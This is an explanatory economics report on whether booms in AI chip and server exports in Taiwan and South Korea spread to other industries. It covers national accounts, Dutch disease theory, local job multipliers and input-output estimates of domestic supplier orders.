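# Does AI-driven growth reach the rest of the economy? Early evidence from Taiwan and South Korea

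## The question, and why Taiwan and South Korea are used to test it

AI-driven growth is economic growth that comes from demand for artificial intelligence (AI). A country can get it by selling AI hardware, meaning the chips, memory, servers and parts for the data centres where companies train and run AI models. It can also get it when its own firms, hospitals and offices use AI to produce more with the same staff. Newspapers use the same phrase for both, but the gains start in different places. When a hospital uses AI to read scans faster, the gain starts there and spreads as more hospitals adopt the tool. A chip company's gain from selling more chips reaches everyone else only when the money moves on, as orders, wages, taxes or in some other form.

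Taiwan and South Korea are mainly a test of what happens when a country sells AI hardware. Using AI at work adds something to their growth, but little compared with what they earn from making chips and servers. They are good places to look because the industry is very large in both, and because the boom came from outside, when a few American companies decided to build data centres on a huge scale. But the test is narrow, because what has happened so far to shopkeepers in Taipei or builders in Seoul is not enough to determine what would happen in a country that buys AI and uses it well.

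### What the two countries sell, and to whom

Taiwan is best known for making chips that other companies design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract manufacturer of these chips. Taiwan supplies companies including Nvidia and Apple, according to AsiaOne's *AI boom predicted to drive Taiwan's economy to grow fastest* (2026). *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), by AMRO, a body that monitors East Asian economies, puts TSMC's share of production with the most advanced processes above 90%.

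Taiwanese firms also build the servers and graphics cards that hold such chips. Electronics and communications products made up 74.0% of Taiwan's exports in 2025, up from 44.8% in 2017, according to the central bank's annual report for 2025 (*114 年中央銀行年報*). The United States took 30.9% of all exports, more than China and Hong Kong together. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon drove that demand, raising their planned capital spending for 2025 from about $320 billion early in the year to more than $400 billion by its end. The bank adds that some customers bought early to get ahead of American tariffs, so AI does not explain all of that year's growth.

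According to AMRO, about two-thirds of South Korea's chip exports are memory chips, which store data and feed it to processors. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix supply roughly three-quarters of the world's DRAM, the main type of working memory. They also dominate high-bandwidth memory, a faster and more profitable kind that AI servers need in large amounts.

South Korea's chips take a longer path to the final buyer than Taiwan's. About 60% of South Korea's chip exports over the past decade went to China and Hong Kong, partly because factories there put the chips into finished machines. Still, the same American companies provide most of the money behind the current boom. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle account for 75% of the world's AI investment in 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks* (2026).

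Estimates of the semiconductor industry's size depend on what they count as part of it. Oxford Economics' *The macro impact of the AI boom in Taiwan and South Korea* (2024) put semiconductors at 22.3% of Taiwan's GDP and 10.0% of South Korea's, before most of the boom. AMRO's estimate for South Korea in 2025 is 7–8% of GDP, including materials, equipment, logistics and construction. South Korea's chip exports that year were $173.4 billion, or 24.4% of its total exports.

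Those shares are already out of date for South Korea. 이 (2026), in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체' [종합]*, reported that computers, electronics and optical equipment, a category that includes chips, averaged 7.5% of GDP at current prices from 2022 to 2025. The share was 20.7% in the first half of 2026. Most of the jump came from the price of memory, since a country can't build enough factories in six months to explain it.

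### The headline figures

On 27 November 2026 Taiwan's statistics agency, the Directorate-General of Budget, Accounting and Statistics (DGBAS), raised its 2026 growth forecast to 13.28%, from 11.05% in August. That would be the fastest growth since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). Output in the third quarter was 14.39% higher than a year earlier. DGBAS expects growth of 6.51% in 2027 and record goods exports of $938.6 billion in 2026.

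A day before, the Bank of Korea (BOK), South Korea's central bank, had raised its own growth forecasts to 3.9% for 2026 and 4.1% for 2027. The 2027 forecast was previously 2.9%, and the increase is the largest the bank has made to a next-year forecast since it began publishing them in 2008, according to *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (Lee, 2026) in The Korea Times. Xinhua's *S. Korea's central bank raises 2027 growth forecast to 4.1 pct* (2026) lists similar forecasts for 2026 of 3.9% from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), 3.8% from the Korea Development Institute (KDI) and 3.7% from the OECD. For 2027, the BOK is more optimistic than the IMF, which forecasts 3.3%.

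Growth of 13.28% in Taiwan and 3.9% in South Korea does not show that Taiwan's boom is more than three times as large. South Korean exports in October 2026 were 93.7% higher than a year earlier, so the economy's much slower growth needs some explaining.

### Why a doubled price does not raise GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a period. Nominal GDP is calculated with the prices at the time, while real GDP uses the prices of a base year, so real GDP changes only when the amount produced changes. In news reports, "growth" almost always means growth in real GDP.

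Suppose a country produces only chips and haircuts. It sells 100 chips abroad at $10 each, spends the earnings on imported oil, and sells $1,000 worth of haircuts at home. Then the price of a chip doubles, while the number of chips sold and all other prices, including that of oil, stay the same.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 100 | 100 | none |
| Price of a chip | $10 | $20 | +100% |
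| Haircuts | $1,000 | $1,000 | none |
| Nominal GDP | $2,000 | $3,000 | +50% |
| Real GDP | $2,000 | $2,000 | none |
| Real gross domestic income | $2,000 | $3,000 | +50% |

Real GDP has not changed, because the country has not produced any more than before. But the country is richer, because the same 100 chips now buy twice as much oil. Its terms of trade, the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports, have doubled. Gross domestic income (GDI) is real GDP adjusted for the purchasing power a country gains or loses when its terms of trade change. In this example the adjustment, or trading gain, is the extra $1,000 of oil.

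South Korea in the first quarter of 2026 looked a good deal like this. Real GDP was 3.8% higher than a year earlier and real GDI 13.2% higher. Choi, writing in July in *The 'price' of semiconductor determines the signs of recovery in domestic demand*, called the gap of 9.4 percentage points the largest since the series began in 1960. The levels in KDI's *Republic of Korea Economic Bulletin* (2026), in trillions of won at 2020 prices, make it possible to split the gain:

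| | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 553.2 | 574.1 | 20.9 |
| Real GDI | 541.5 | 612.8 | 71.3 |
| GDI minus GDP | −11.7 | 38.7 | 50.4 |

South Korea's real income rose by 71.3 trillion won, about 21 trillion from producing more and about 50 trillion from better prices. War in the Middle East was making oil more expensive at the time, so the price improvement came from higher export prices. Earlier improvements, such as the one in 2015–2016, came mostly from cheaper imports.

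The trading gain has kept growing and reached 75.1 trillion won in the third quarter, according to the accounts the BOK published in December (임, 2026, *한은 "올해 1인당 국민소득 4만5000달러 넘을 듯"⋯민간소비는 뒷걸음*). Nominal GDP was 29.7% higher than a year earlier, the biggest rise since 1979, while real GDP was 3.5% higher.

Taiwan's boom has come much more from increased output than South Korea's has. On preliminary figures for 2025, Taiwan's real GDP grew by 8.68% and its real gross national income, which adds the trading gain and net income from abroad, grew by 9.59%. GDP growth therefore captures most of Taiwan's boom in 2025, but it misses most of the current one in South Korea.

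### What counts as spillover

Spillover is a rise in output, jobs or income outside the chip and AI hardware industry that would not have happened without that industry's boom. Measuring it requires comparing the country with how it would have done in the same year without the boom, which nobody can observe.

Neither GDP nor GDI growth is evidence of spillover. In the example above, GDI rose by half, but the barbers earned the same as before. Spillover would begin when a chip worker whose pay had risen bought an extra haircut. Volume growth has the same problem. If an industry makes up a fifth of the economy and expands by 20%, it adds four percentage points to GDP growth even if no other industry grows. This is close to the situation in South Korea, where chips and electronics make up a fifth of GDP. 이 points out that their larger share by itself makes total growth swing more with the chip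 cycle.

In South Korea, average household income fell by 2.1% after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, even though real GDP rose by 3.5% (김, 2026, *GDP 3.4% 성장에도 가계 실질소득 2년반 만에 감소…하위 20% 근로소득 9.2%↓*).

The statistics office named a 15.4% fall in public transfers to households as the main drag on income. Transfers had been higher a year earlier because the government gave spending vouchers to the whole population. Household income might have fallen further without the chip boom, so the drop in income does not prove that nothing spilled over.

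Other events affected spending and wages in both countries at the same time as the money from chips. South Korea's central bank raised interest rates three times between July and November 2026, and share prices fell sharply in the second half of the year. Taiwan's government gave every resident NT$10,000 in late 2025, a few months after American tariff threats had frightened shoppers. Economists therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the boom, and their findings depend on how well they do so. They can, for instance, compare towns with and without chip plants, or run a model of the economy with chip earnings held down.

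### How the money could get out, and whether it has

A chip boom can reach the rest of the economy by several routes. Chip companies buy materials, machines, construction and electricity, some of it from domestic firms. They pay their staff more, mainly through bonuses, and the staff spend part of the extra. They pay dividends, and when their share prices rise, shareholders feel richer and may spend more. They pay more profit tax, which the government can spend, pass on to households or save. They build new plants, which creates work for builders and equipment makers well before the plants produce any chips. A boom can also hurt other industries by driving up wages or the exchange rate, which economists call Dutch disease.

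Many observers in South Korea think that little of the growth has reached the rest of the economy so far. Private consumption fell by 0.2% in the third quarter, its first quarterly fall in nearly four years, while the economy grew by about 1%. The newspaper Chosun Ilbo doubted whether the windfall could trickle down at all, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's semiconductor boom masks consumption slump amid rate hikes, stock rout* (2026). In a study of 12 November, KDI tried to isolate the boom's effect on consumption in 2026 and estimated it at close to zero, as 홍 (2026) reported in *경상흑자 4.3배 늘어도 가계 실질소득 2.1% 감소⋯반도체 낙수효과 한계*. Barclays also calls itself more sceptical than the BOK.

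The BOK accepts most of this about 2026 but disagrees about what comes next. Its governor, Shin Hyun-song, expects South Korean chip companies to make operating profits of nearly 700 trillion won this year, more than a fifth of national income. He said on 26 November that this money "will not disappear into a black hole" because it will flow back as corporate taxes, dividends and investment. All of these take time, as do bonuses. The bank cut its forecast for consumption growth in 2026 to 1.8% but expects 2.4% in 2027, and one of its deputy governors said the effects should become clearer from the first quarter of 2027.

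Both camps would predict a near-zero effect in the first year, so KDI's estimate cannot decide between them. The BOK's date is useful because without one, no number of bad quarters could disprove a claim of delay. Even the BOK does not expect a large effect. It thinks households will spend a smaller share of this money than of an ordinary rise in income, because so much of it arrives as one-off bonuses for workers in a single industry.

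Taiwan's figures fit the idea of a delay somewhat better. Private consumption grew by only 1.46% in 2025, while the economy grew by 8.68%. DGBAS forecasts consumption growth of 4.74% for 2026, citing company earnings, wages and dividends among the reasons. Some of that recovery would probably have come anyway, since Taiwan's central bank attributes the weak 2025 figure largely to the tariff scare.

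## What economic theory says about a boom in one industry

Suppose chips make up 10% of an economy, and in one year chip output grows by 50% while everything else grows by 1%. GDP then grows by 0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 1 = 5.9%, which is fast, even though 90% of the economy grew by only 1%.

The 5.9% also leaves open whether the boom did anything for the other nine-tenths. That depends on how fast they would have grown without it:

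| Growth of the rest without the boom | Actual growth of the rest | Boom's effect on GDP growth through the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | +0.45 points |
| 1% | 1% | none |
| 2% | 1% | −0.9 points |

Statisticians would publish the same 5.9% in each case, although the boom helped other industries in the top row and hurt them in the bottom row.

If the boom continues, GDP growth rises further because chips make up a larger share of the economy. After one such year that share is 14.2%, so a second identical year would bring GDP growth of 7.9%, with the rest of the economy still growing at 1%. If chip output instead fell back to where it started, GDP would shrink by 3.9%, even with the same 1% growth elsewhere.

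### Hulten's theorem

Charles Hulten, an American economist, gave sums of this kind a theoretical footing in 1978. His theorem concerns an industry that becomes more productive, meaning that it gets more output from the same inputs:

growth in GDP ≈ (the industry's sales ÷ GDP) × growth in the industry's productivity

The formula uses the industry's sales, which are larger than its contribution to GDP, because a more productive chip plant gets more out of the silicon, gases and electricity it buys as well as its own staff. If chip makers' sales equal 20% of GDP and they learn to make 10% more chips from the same inputs, GDP rises by about 2%.

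The formula does not depend on who buys from whom. Chip makers may hire more people and their suppliers may expand, but in Hulten's economy everyone already has a job, and wages match what each worker adds. A welder who moves to a chip supplier gives up work worth about as much elsewhere, so the move adds almost nothing to total output. For a boom to raise output elsewhere, one of Hulten's assumptions has to be wrong. For example, some workers may have been idle or in jobs that made poor use of them, or other firms may have become more productive too.

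The theorem is also an approximation for small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends it to large shocks to products that buyers can't easily do without. This almost tripled the paper's estimate of how much the oil shocks of the 1970s cut world output. One reason is that an industry's weight changes during the shock. World spending on oil rose from about 2% of GDP in 1970 to about 7.5% around 1980, according to NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*. Electronics nearly tripled its share of South Korea's GDP in far less time, so the formula would give very different answers with last year's weight and this year's.

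When an export's price rises but its quantity doesn't, the gain is in real income, as in the example of chips and haircuts. By a similar rule, the gain is roughly the export's share of GDP multiplied by the percentage rise in its price.

### Ways a boom could help other industries

A boom in one industry reaches the rest of the economy most directly through orders to domestic suppliers. This route is weaker when the industry's exports have a high import content (the share of an export's value that pays for imported parts, materials and machines). It also depends on suppliers being able to produce more without taking staff off work for other customers. Input–output tables can measure where the orders go, but the usual multipliers rest on the assumption that the staff are available.

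How much of a rise in income households spend depends on how long they expect it to last. Milton Friedman argued in 1957 that people base their spending on their permanent income, roughly the average income they expect over the years, and save most of a temporary gain. For example, if a 40-year-old engineer expects to live another 40 years and spreads a one-off bonus of 40 million won evenly over them, she spends 1 million won a year, or 2.5% of the bonus, ignoring interest. If she expects the same bonus every year until she is 60, she can spend 20 million won a year, half of each bonus.

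Real households don't always behave as this theory predicts. People with no savings who can't borrow tend to spend a windfall quickly, and nobody knows how long the memory-chip boom will last. Card-spending data from towns with chip plants can show what share of their bonuses people spend.

The same reasoning applies to a whole country. *Booming Sector and Dutch Disease Economics* (Corden, 1984), a survey of the theory, considers an oil exporter that expects a price rise to be temporary. It makes sense for such a country to save during the boom, run a trade surplus, and live partly off the savings afterwards. Soaring income, flat consumption and a large surplus could therefore mean that careful households are saving because they doubt the boom will last, or that the money never reached them. People can also overestimate a boom. Corden's example is Mexico in 1981–82, when the government raised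 spending and unions won higher wages because they expected oil money.

A boom can reach the rest of the economy through public spending only if the government spends the extra tax it collects. If it pays off debt instead, little else changes in the short run. Chodorow-Reich (2019) reviewed studies that compare regions receiving different amounts of government money, and estimated that each extra dollar of spending raises a whole country's output by about $1.70 or more. That estimate assumes a closed economy in which the government borrows the money and the central bank leaves interest rates alone. Taiwan and South Korea import a great deal, and South Korea's central bank has been raising rates, so the effect should be smaller in both countries.

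Spending the revenue from a boom also carries a longer-term risk. Corden notes an argument that the real Dutch disease in the Netherlands was spending gas revenue on social services that the country could not sustain and found politically difficult to cut.

Reinvested profits help domestic builders and equipment makers if the new plant is at home and not all of its machines are imported. This benefit also depends on firms' expectations, because a plant takes years to pay for itself. Corden expects a firm to invest less if it thinks a price rise is temporary.

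Orders, pay, taxes and new plants spread a boom by raising demand, whereas learning between firms raises what other firms can produce. An engineer may leave a chip maker for a car-parts firm, or a supplier may use what it learned from a demanding customer to serve others. This route depends on people changing jobs and on their know-how being useful outside chips. It is also the slowest route and the hardest to measure.

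Some of the evidence for learning comes from geography. Moretti (2010), in *Local Labor Markets*, reports that factories in the most productive American areas are about three times as productive as those in the least productive. Firms there may learn from their neighbours, but more productive firms may also choose to locate there, and the gap alone doesn't show how much each explains.

### Moretti's local multiplier

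The best-known measure of spillover is Enrico Moretti's local multiplier, the number of local service jobs that result from one new job in an industry that sells outside the city. A new engineer buys haircuts, meals and medical care, which local workers provide. *Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden* (Moretti and Thulin, 2012) presents Moretti's 2010 estimates for the US alongside new ones for Sweden.

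Moretti used census data for American metropolitan areas in 1980, 1990 and 2000. He predicted each city's factory job growth from the industries it started with and how those industries did nationally, because local changes such as falling crime or better schools might attract both factory and service jobs. For example, a city with many computer makers should gain factory jobs when the computer industry booms nationally, whatever happens to its schools.

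With that method, one extra manufacturing job led to about 1.6 jobs in local services over ten years. The figure for a high-tech job was 4.9, which Moretti and Thulin attribute to higher pay and the benefits of firms being close together. For skilled jobs in general it was 2.5, but the margin of error was wide enough to include zero. Other industries that sell outside the city gained no significant number of jobs.

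The 4.9 multiplier is widely cited outside economics. Brookings' *Multiplier Effects* quotes Moretti's book on the subject to argue that innovation is especially good for ordinary workers. But the estimates are less solid than that use suggests. In *Local Multipliers in United States Cities*, van Dijk (2015) obtained Moretti's files and reproduced the 1.59 multiplier for manufacturing exactly. It fell to 0.84 when van Dijk counted some services, such as New York finance, as selling outside the city, treated the two decades equally, and left each city out of the national trend used to predict its growth. The 4.9 came from the same general approach, so it deserves similar caution.

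*Job Creation during Korea's Transition to a Knowledge Economy* (Choi, 2022) uses a version of Moretti's method to produce an estimate for South Korea, covering 237 districts between 1995 and 2016.

| Setting | One new job in | Extra local service jobs |
|---|---|---|
| US cities, 1980–2000 (Moretti) | manufacturing | 1.6 |
| US cities, 1980–2000 (Moretti) | high tech | 4.9 |
| US cities, 1980–2000 (van Dijk) | industries selling outside the city | 0.84 |
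| Sweden, 1995–2007 | industries selling outside the region | about 0.5 |
| Sweden, 1995–2007 | high-tech manufacturing | about 1 |
| South Korea, 1995–2016 | manufacturing | 0.5 |
| South Korea, 1995–2016 | services sold outside the district | 1.1 to 2.3 |

For a chip boom in South Korea, 0.5 is a better starting point than 4.9. However, Choi's figure covers all manufacturing, and chip workers earn far more than the average factory worker.

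Even an accurate local multiplier overstates the effect on a country. A growing city can draw waiters and builders from elsewhere, which keeps wages down and lets its services expand. A country has fewer people to draw on, and when a waiter moves to a chip town from within the country, another town loses one. Moretti and Thulin therefore treat the local multiplier as an upper limit for the national one.

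The multiplier is also based on new jobs, so it is less useful for studying a boom driven by higher prices. If memory makers double their profits with almost the same staff, they add few jobs for the multiplier to apply to. Their workers may still spend more because of bonuses, but how much more depends on their pay and how much of it they save.

### How Dutch disease works, step by step

All of this assumes that somebody is free to do the extra work. When nobody is, the workers have to come from other industries. The term "Dutch disease" comes from the Netherlands, where natural gas discoveries in the 1960s hurt manufacturers. The earliest printed use Corden could find was in *The Economist* in 1977. *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982) introduced the standard model.

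Their model economy has three sectors, which are a booming exporter (here, the chip industry), other manufacturers, and services. Chips and other manufactured goods sell at world prices, which the country is too small to change. Services sell only at home, so their price depends on local demand. In the simplest version, the number of workers is fixed, and all workers have jobs and can move between sectors, while each sector keeps its own machines and buildings. The boom then works through two channels.

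1. Chip makers become more productive, or the world price of chips rises. Either way an extra worker is now worth more to them, so they offer higher wages and hire.
2. Those workers leave other factories and service firms. Corden and Neary call this the resource movement effect. Other manufacturers produce less because they have fewer people.
3. The country is richer and spends some of the extra income. More demand for manufactured goods just brings in more imports at the same price, but nobody can import a haircut, so the price of services rises. This is the spending effect.
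4. Service firms can now afford to pay more, and they hire too. Wages go up again, and other manufacturers lose more workers.

The manufacturers suffer because they can't pass higher wages on to their customers. A machine-tool maker that sells a tool for $100 might spend $60 on wages and $30 on imported parts, and keep $10. If wages rise by 10%, its profit falls to $4. A hairdresser whose wage bill goes up can charge more, because every other hairdresser in town faces the same rise.

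In this version of the model, Corden and Neary predict that other manufacturers lose output, jobs and profits, and that the country's trade balance in their goods worsens. Wages rise relative to the price of traded goods, but workers may not be better off, because they also buy services, which have become more expensive. Service output can rise or fall, because the spending effect raises it and the resource movement effect lowers it.

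A boom raises the real exchange rate, which Corden and Neary define as the price of services relative to traded goods. This can happen through a stronger currency, when exporters sell their dollars for won or Taiwan dollars, or through faster inflation at home. Corden and Neary treat the stronger currency as a symptom of the economy adjusting to the boom, though people often blame it for other exporters' trouble.

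Higher wages can both spread the gains from a boom and harm other industries. When restaurants raise waiters' pay, machine-tool makers competing for the same workers have to match it.

For chips, the spending effect should matter more than the movement of workers. Memory plants need expensive machinery and relatively few workers, and a price rise lifts profits even if no plant hires anyone. *Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary* makes the same point about any industry that can raise output at almost no extra cost. Corden calls the extreme case an enclave, an industry that takes no workers from the rest of the economy. Its boom must raise service output as long as people spend some of the money on services. Engineers may be an exception, because chip makers compete for them with other technology firms even when total hiring is small.

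### When the squeeze fails to appear

If there are idle workers, a booming industry can grow without taking workers from other firms. Corden and Neary show that the resource movement effect then disappears, while the spending effect works as usual. Spillover becomes easier because restaurants and builders can hire people who had no job. But a boom can also cause unemployment. Corden expects some workers in a shrinking industry to lose their jobs if they can't easily change trades and won't accept lower pay.

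Over a longer period, firms can move capital as well as workers, and a boom can then make other manufacturing grow. Suppose capital can move between services and other manufacturing, and other manufacturing uses more capital per worker. When chip makers draw workers away, the resource movement effect makes other manufacturing grow because it needs fewer workers for its capital. The spending effect still tends to shrink it. If capital moves freely among all three sectors, the outcome depends on how they rank by capital per worker. Other manufacturing is certain to shrink in only two of the six possible rankings. A fall in other exports is therefore a reasonable first guess, but not a certainty.

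Foreign workers can ease the labor shortage, although Corden finds that some of the squeeze remains if the boom and the new workers create extra demand for services. Foreign shareholders weaken the spending effect because they spend much of their income abroad.

A central bank can also stop the currency from rising by buying foreign currency. To offset the effect on the money supply, the bank sells bonds or the government runs a budget surplus. Corden calls this exchange rate protection. The policy helps other exporters by holding down spending at home, so restaurants and builders miss out on business they would otherwise have gained. Corden prefers subsidizing the struggling industries directly, because a weak currency also protects the booming industry and leaves the country with more foreign assets than it needs.

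A boom may hurt domestic buyers of the booming product even if wages and the exchange rate don't change. Corden and Neary show that a rise in the price of an input affects the firms that use it like a step backwards in technology. In a country that makes both memory and the phones, computers and cars that contain it, a high memory price helps the memory makers but hurts the firms that make those other products.

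In this model, an industry declines if it does worse than it would have without the boom. An export industry that grows by 2% still has Dutch disease if it would otherwise have grown by 4%. An industry can also shrink during a boom for unrelated reasons. Corden had expected North Sea oil to give Britain Dutch disease, and the pound did rise sharply in 1979 and 1980. By 1984 he was persuaded that the simple model did not fit Britain, and he cited work attributing most of the pound's rise to tight monetary policy.

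### Why a few large firms make the whole economy less stable

A boom in a handful of companies also changes how much a country's growth varies from year to year. Economists used to assume that good years at some firms cancel out bad years at others. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) begins with an economy of a million firms of equal size, each with output that typically swings by 12% a year, independently of the others. Total output would then swing by only 0.012% a year, far too little to explain real booms and recessions.

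Real firms are very unequal, and Gabaix's granular hypothesis is that the largest are big enough to move the total by themselves. If all firms are equally volatile, his formula is:

volatility of GDP = volatility of a typical firm × √(sum of each firm's squared sales-to-GDP ratio)

Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. Gabaix estimates that the ups and downs of the 100 largest American firms account for about a third of the variation in US growth. In smaller countries, a single company can matter more. Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000, according to OECD figures he cites.

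He also cites work from the 2000s that put the sales of Samsung and Hyundai at 22% of South Korea's GDP. If each company accounted for half of that, and its sales swung by 12% a year independently of the other's, the two would make GDP swing by about 1.9% a year. If their sales always moved together, the swing would be 2.6%. These figures are rough, since a multinational's sales include goods it makes abroad. The second case is closer to the present one because Samsung and SK hynix sell memory to the same few buyers, so a bad year for one is likely to be a bad year for the other.

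di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) find the pattern across countries. An economy with about 0.5% of world GDP, such as Poland or South Africa, is roughly twice as volatile as the United States, and their model with very large firms produces a similar gap. Using data on French firms from 1993 to 2007, di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean (2018), in *Foreign Shocks as Granular Fluctuations*, found that larger firms react more strongly to growth abroad. The largest firms are therefore the main channel through which foreign booms and slumps reach France. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix play that part for American spending on data centres.

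Growth concentrated in a few companies can still spread to the rest of the economy, but so can a downturn. Suppliers, shops and tax offices that come to rely on three companies will take in less money when those companies have a bad year.

### What one would expect to see

Spreading and harm can happen at the same time, with restaurants hiring while machine-tool makers shrink, so each needs its own evidence.

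- If the boom is spreading, suppliers, builders and service firms should produce more, and employ more people or pay them better, than similar firms and towns that chip money has not reached. The gains should appear after the bonuses, orders or public spending that are supposed to cause them.
- If it is not spreading, GDP or GDI should rise while output, jobs and pay elsewhere stay on their old path. The money should be traceable to company accounts, shareholders abroad, household savings or a smaller public debt.
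- If it is harming others, exporters outside chips should lose output, staff or profits as their wages, input costs or currency rise. They should also do worse than the same industries in countries without a chip boom, since weak world demand would hurt those too.

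## Input–output tables: what chip exports buy from domestic suppliers

Orders to suppliers are the easiest route to measure, because statistics agencies already publish input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The chip industry's column lists what chip makers bought in one year from each domestic industry and from abroad. Subtracting these purchases from sales leaves value added, which covers wages, profits, taxes and wear on machines.

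Take an invented economy with only two industries. For every $100 of output, each industry spends its money like this:

| Per $100 of output | Chip industry | Rest of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from the chip industry | $10 | $1 |
| Bought from the rest of the economy | $15 | $40 |
| Imports | $25 | $9 |
| Value added | $50 | $50 |

Now foreign customers order an extra $100 of chips. To fill the order, chip makers need $10 of chips and $15 of other goods. The firms that make those need inputs too, and so do their suppliers. Each round is smaller than the one before:

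| | Chip output | Other output |
|---|---|---|
| Export order | 100 | 0 |
| Inputs for the order | 10 | 15 |
| Inputs for those inputs | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| All later rounds | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Total | 111.4 | 27.9 |

Two equations give the same totals without adding up the rounds:

chips = 0.10 × chips + 0.01 × rest + 100

rest = 0.15 × chips + 0.40 × rest

The second equation simplifies to rest = 0.25 × chips. Substituting that into the first gives chip output of 111.4 and other output of 27.9.

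Real tables have far more industries, so statisticians write the equations with matrices. Let x be the list of outputs, f the list of sales to final customers (here, the export order), and A the grid of purchases from domestic industries per unit of output. Each industry's output equals what other industries use plus what final customers buy, or x = Ax + f. Solving for x gives:

x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Here I is the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The entries of (I − A)⁻¹ are the multipliers that agencies publish. In a three-industry example from Pusan National University teaching slides, one extra unit of investment in manufactured goods raises manufacturing output by 1.73 units, services by 0.29 and farming by 0.03.

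Other firms' output rises by $27.9 in the example, but their value added rises by $13.9 because they also buy inputs. Chip makers' value added rises by $55.7. The remaining $30.4 goes abroad, so the import content of these chips is about 30%.

If chip makers switch from domestic to foreign suppliers, the gain to other industries shrinks almost in proportion:

| Domestic purchases outside chips, per $100 of chip output | Extra output elsewhere | Extra value added elsewhere | Import content |
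|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $27.9 | $13.9 | 30% |
| $10 | $18.6 | $9.3 | 35% |
| $5 | $9.3 | $4.6 | 40% |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 44% |

Chip output is about $111 in every row, so the chip industry's export and production figures would look the same whether the economy had many domestic suppliers or none.

### South Korea's coefficients

The BOK published South Korea's newest table, which covers 2024, in September 2026. The first two columns of figures below come from 정 (2026), *반도체 날개 달았지만… 한국 경제 '고용없는 성장' 고착 우려*, and, for the average, from 홍 (2026), *반도체 부가가치율 1년 새 2.7배↑⋯고용효과 하락*. The import column is the remainder, since every won becomes either value added at home or a payment abroad.

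| Spending on South Korean products, 2024 | Output per won | Value added per won | Imports per won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 1.705 | 0.839 | 0.161 |
| Investment | 1.956 | 0.802 | 0.198 |
| Exports | 1.861 | 0.626 | 0.374 |
| Average | 1.808 | 0.759 | 0.241 |

Exports generate more output than consumption does, but much less value added. Value added is the better guide to who gains, because output counts a part again each time it is sold inside a bigger product. A long supply chain therefore raises the output multiplier even if little of the money stays in the country.

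Value added in the chip industry rose from 18.9% of output in 2023 to 50.3% in 2024, so chip makers spent about 50 won on inputs per 100 won of output in 2024. Only 40.8% of that spending went to domestic firms, down from 54.5% in 2020, according to a BOK study of 30 November reported in *반도체 '집중형 호황'⋯삼전닉스 매출 3배 뛸 때 고용 6% 늘었다* (홍, 2026). That implies about 20 won of domestic orders and 29 won of imports per 100 won of chips, which is not far from the invented economy above. Part of the fall came from chips that chip makers use as inputs. Domestic firms supplied 36.7% of these in 2020 and 13.4% in 2024.

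The same BOK study estimated that every 100 won of AI-related exports creates 18.2 won of value added at other firms in South Korea, compared with an average of 34.0 won for the country's five main export industries. The bank also estimated that about three-quarters of the increase in domestic value added since 2023 came from the industries that make the exports.

AMRO blames a shortage of specialised domestic suppliers of advanced materials, chemicals and niche equipment. This shortage left South Korea exposed in 2019, when Japan restricted exports of three materials that South Korean chip and display makers needed.

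These figures also leave out most of the machinery. Input–output tables treat machines that last for years as investment, so the money that pays for them is counted in the chip makers' value added. Much of that money also goes abroad. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, supplies 26.0% of South Korea's imports of chip-making equipment, Japan 23.7% and the United States 16.9%, according to Financial News (2026). Including machines would raise the measured import content of South Korean chips.

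### Jobs per billion won

The tables also come with employment figures, which the BOK uses to calculate how many jobs, including those at suppliers, depend on each billion won (about $680,000) of spending.

| Spending on | Table year | Jobs per billion won |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2023 | 2.4 |
| Cars | 2023 | 5.3 |
| Ships | 2023 | 5.9 |
| Average | 2023 | 8.2 |
| All exports | 2024 | 5.0 |
| All manufactured goods | 2024 | 4.7 |
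| Services | 2024 | 9.5 |
| Average | 2024 | 7.8 |

The 2023 figures are from 임 (2026), *반도체만 호황…"일자리 창출 효과 선박·자동차보다 낮아*. The export figure, which was 5.4 a year earlier, is from 이데일리's *반도체 덕에 수출 비중 ↑…취업유발 5.4명→5.0명* (2026). The BOK's November study gives a similar number for AI-related exports, with 1.0 job at the exporters and 1.5 at their suppliers. The same amount of exports supports 4.3 supplier jobs for cars and 3.8 for ships.

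Chip making produced 16.7% of South Korea's manufacturing value added in 2024 with 5% of its manufacturing workers, according to The Korea Times' *Chipmaking accounts for over 10% of Korea's manufacturing output in 2024* (2026). But part of the gap in jobs per billion won between chips and cars, and part of the fall over time, reflects chip prices. If the price of a chip doubles and a plant makes the same number of chips with the same staff, its jobs per billion won fall by half.

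### What a Taiwanese server contains

Taiwan's chip exports should generate more domestic orders than South Korea's. Lee In-ro, a Bank of Korea researcher, said when presenting the November study that South Korea's strength is memory, while Taiwan's industry covers chip design, manufacturing, packaging and testing, so its firms can buy more of what they need from each other.

That advantage is clearest for TSMC's own chips. It is less clear for servers, because an input–output table gives one average for everything an industry makes, and the average for computers mixes AI servers with ordinary laptops. An unusually large share of an AI server's price goes to a few processors designed by an American company, with South Korean memory attached to them.

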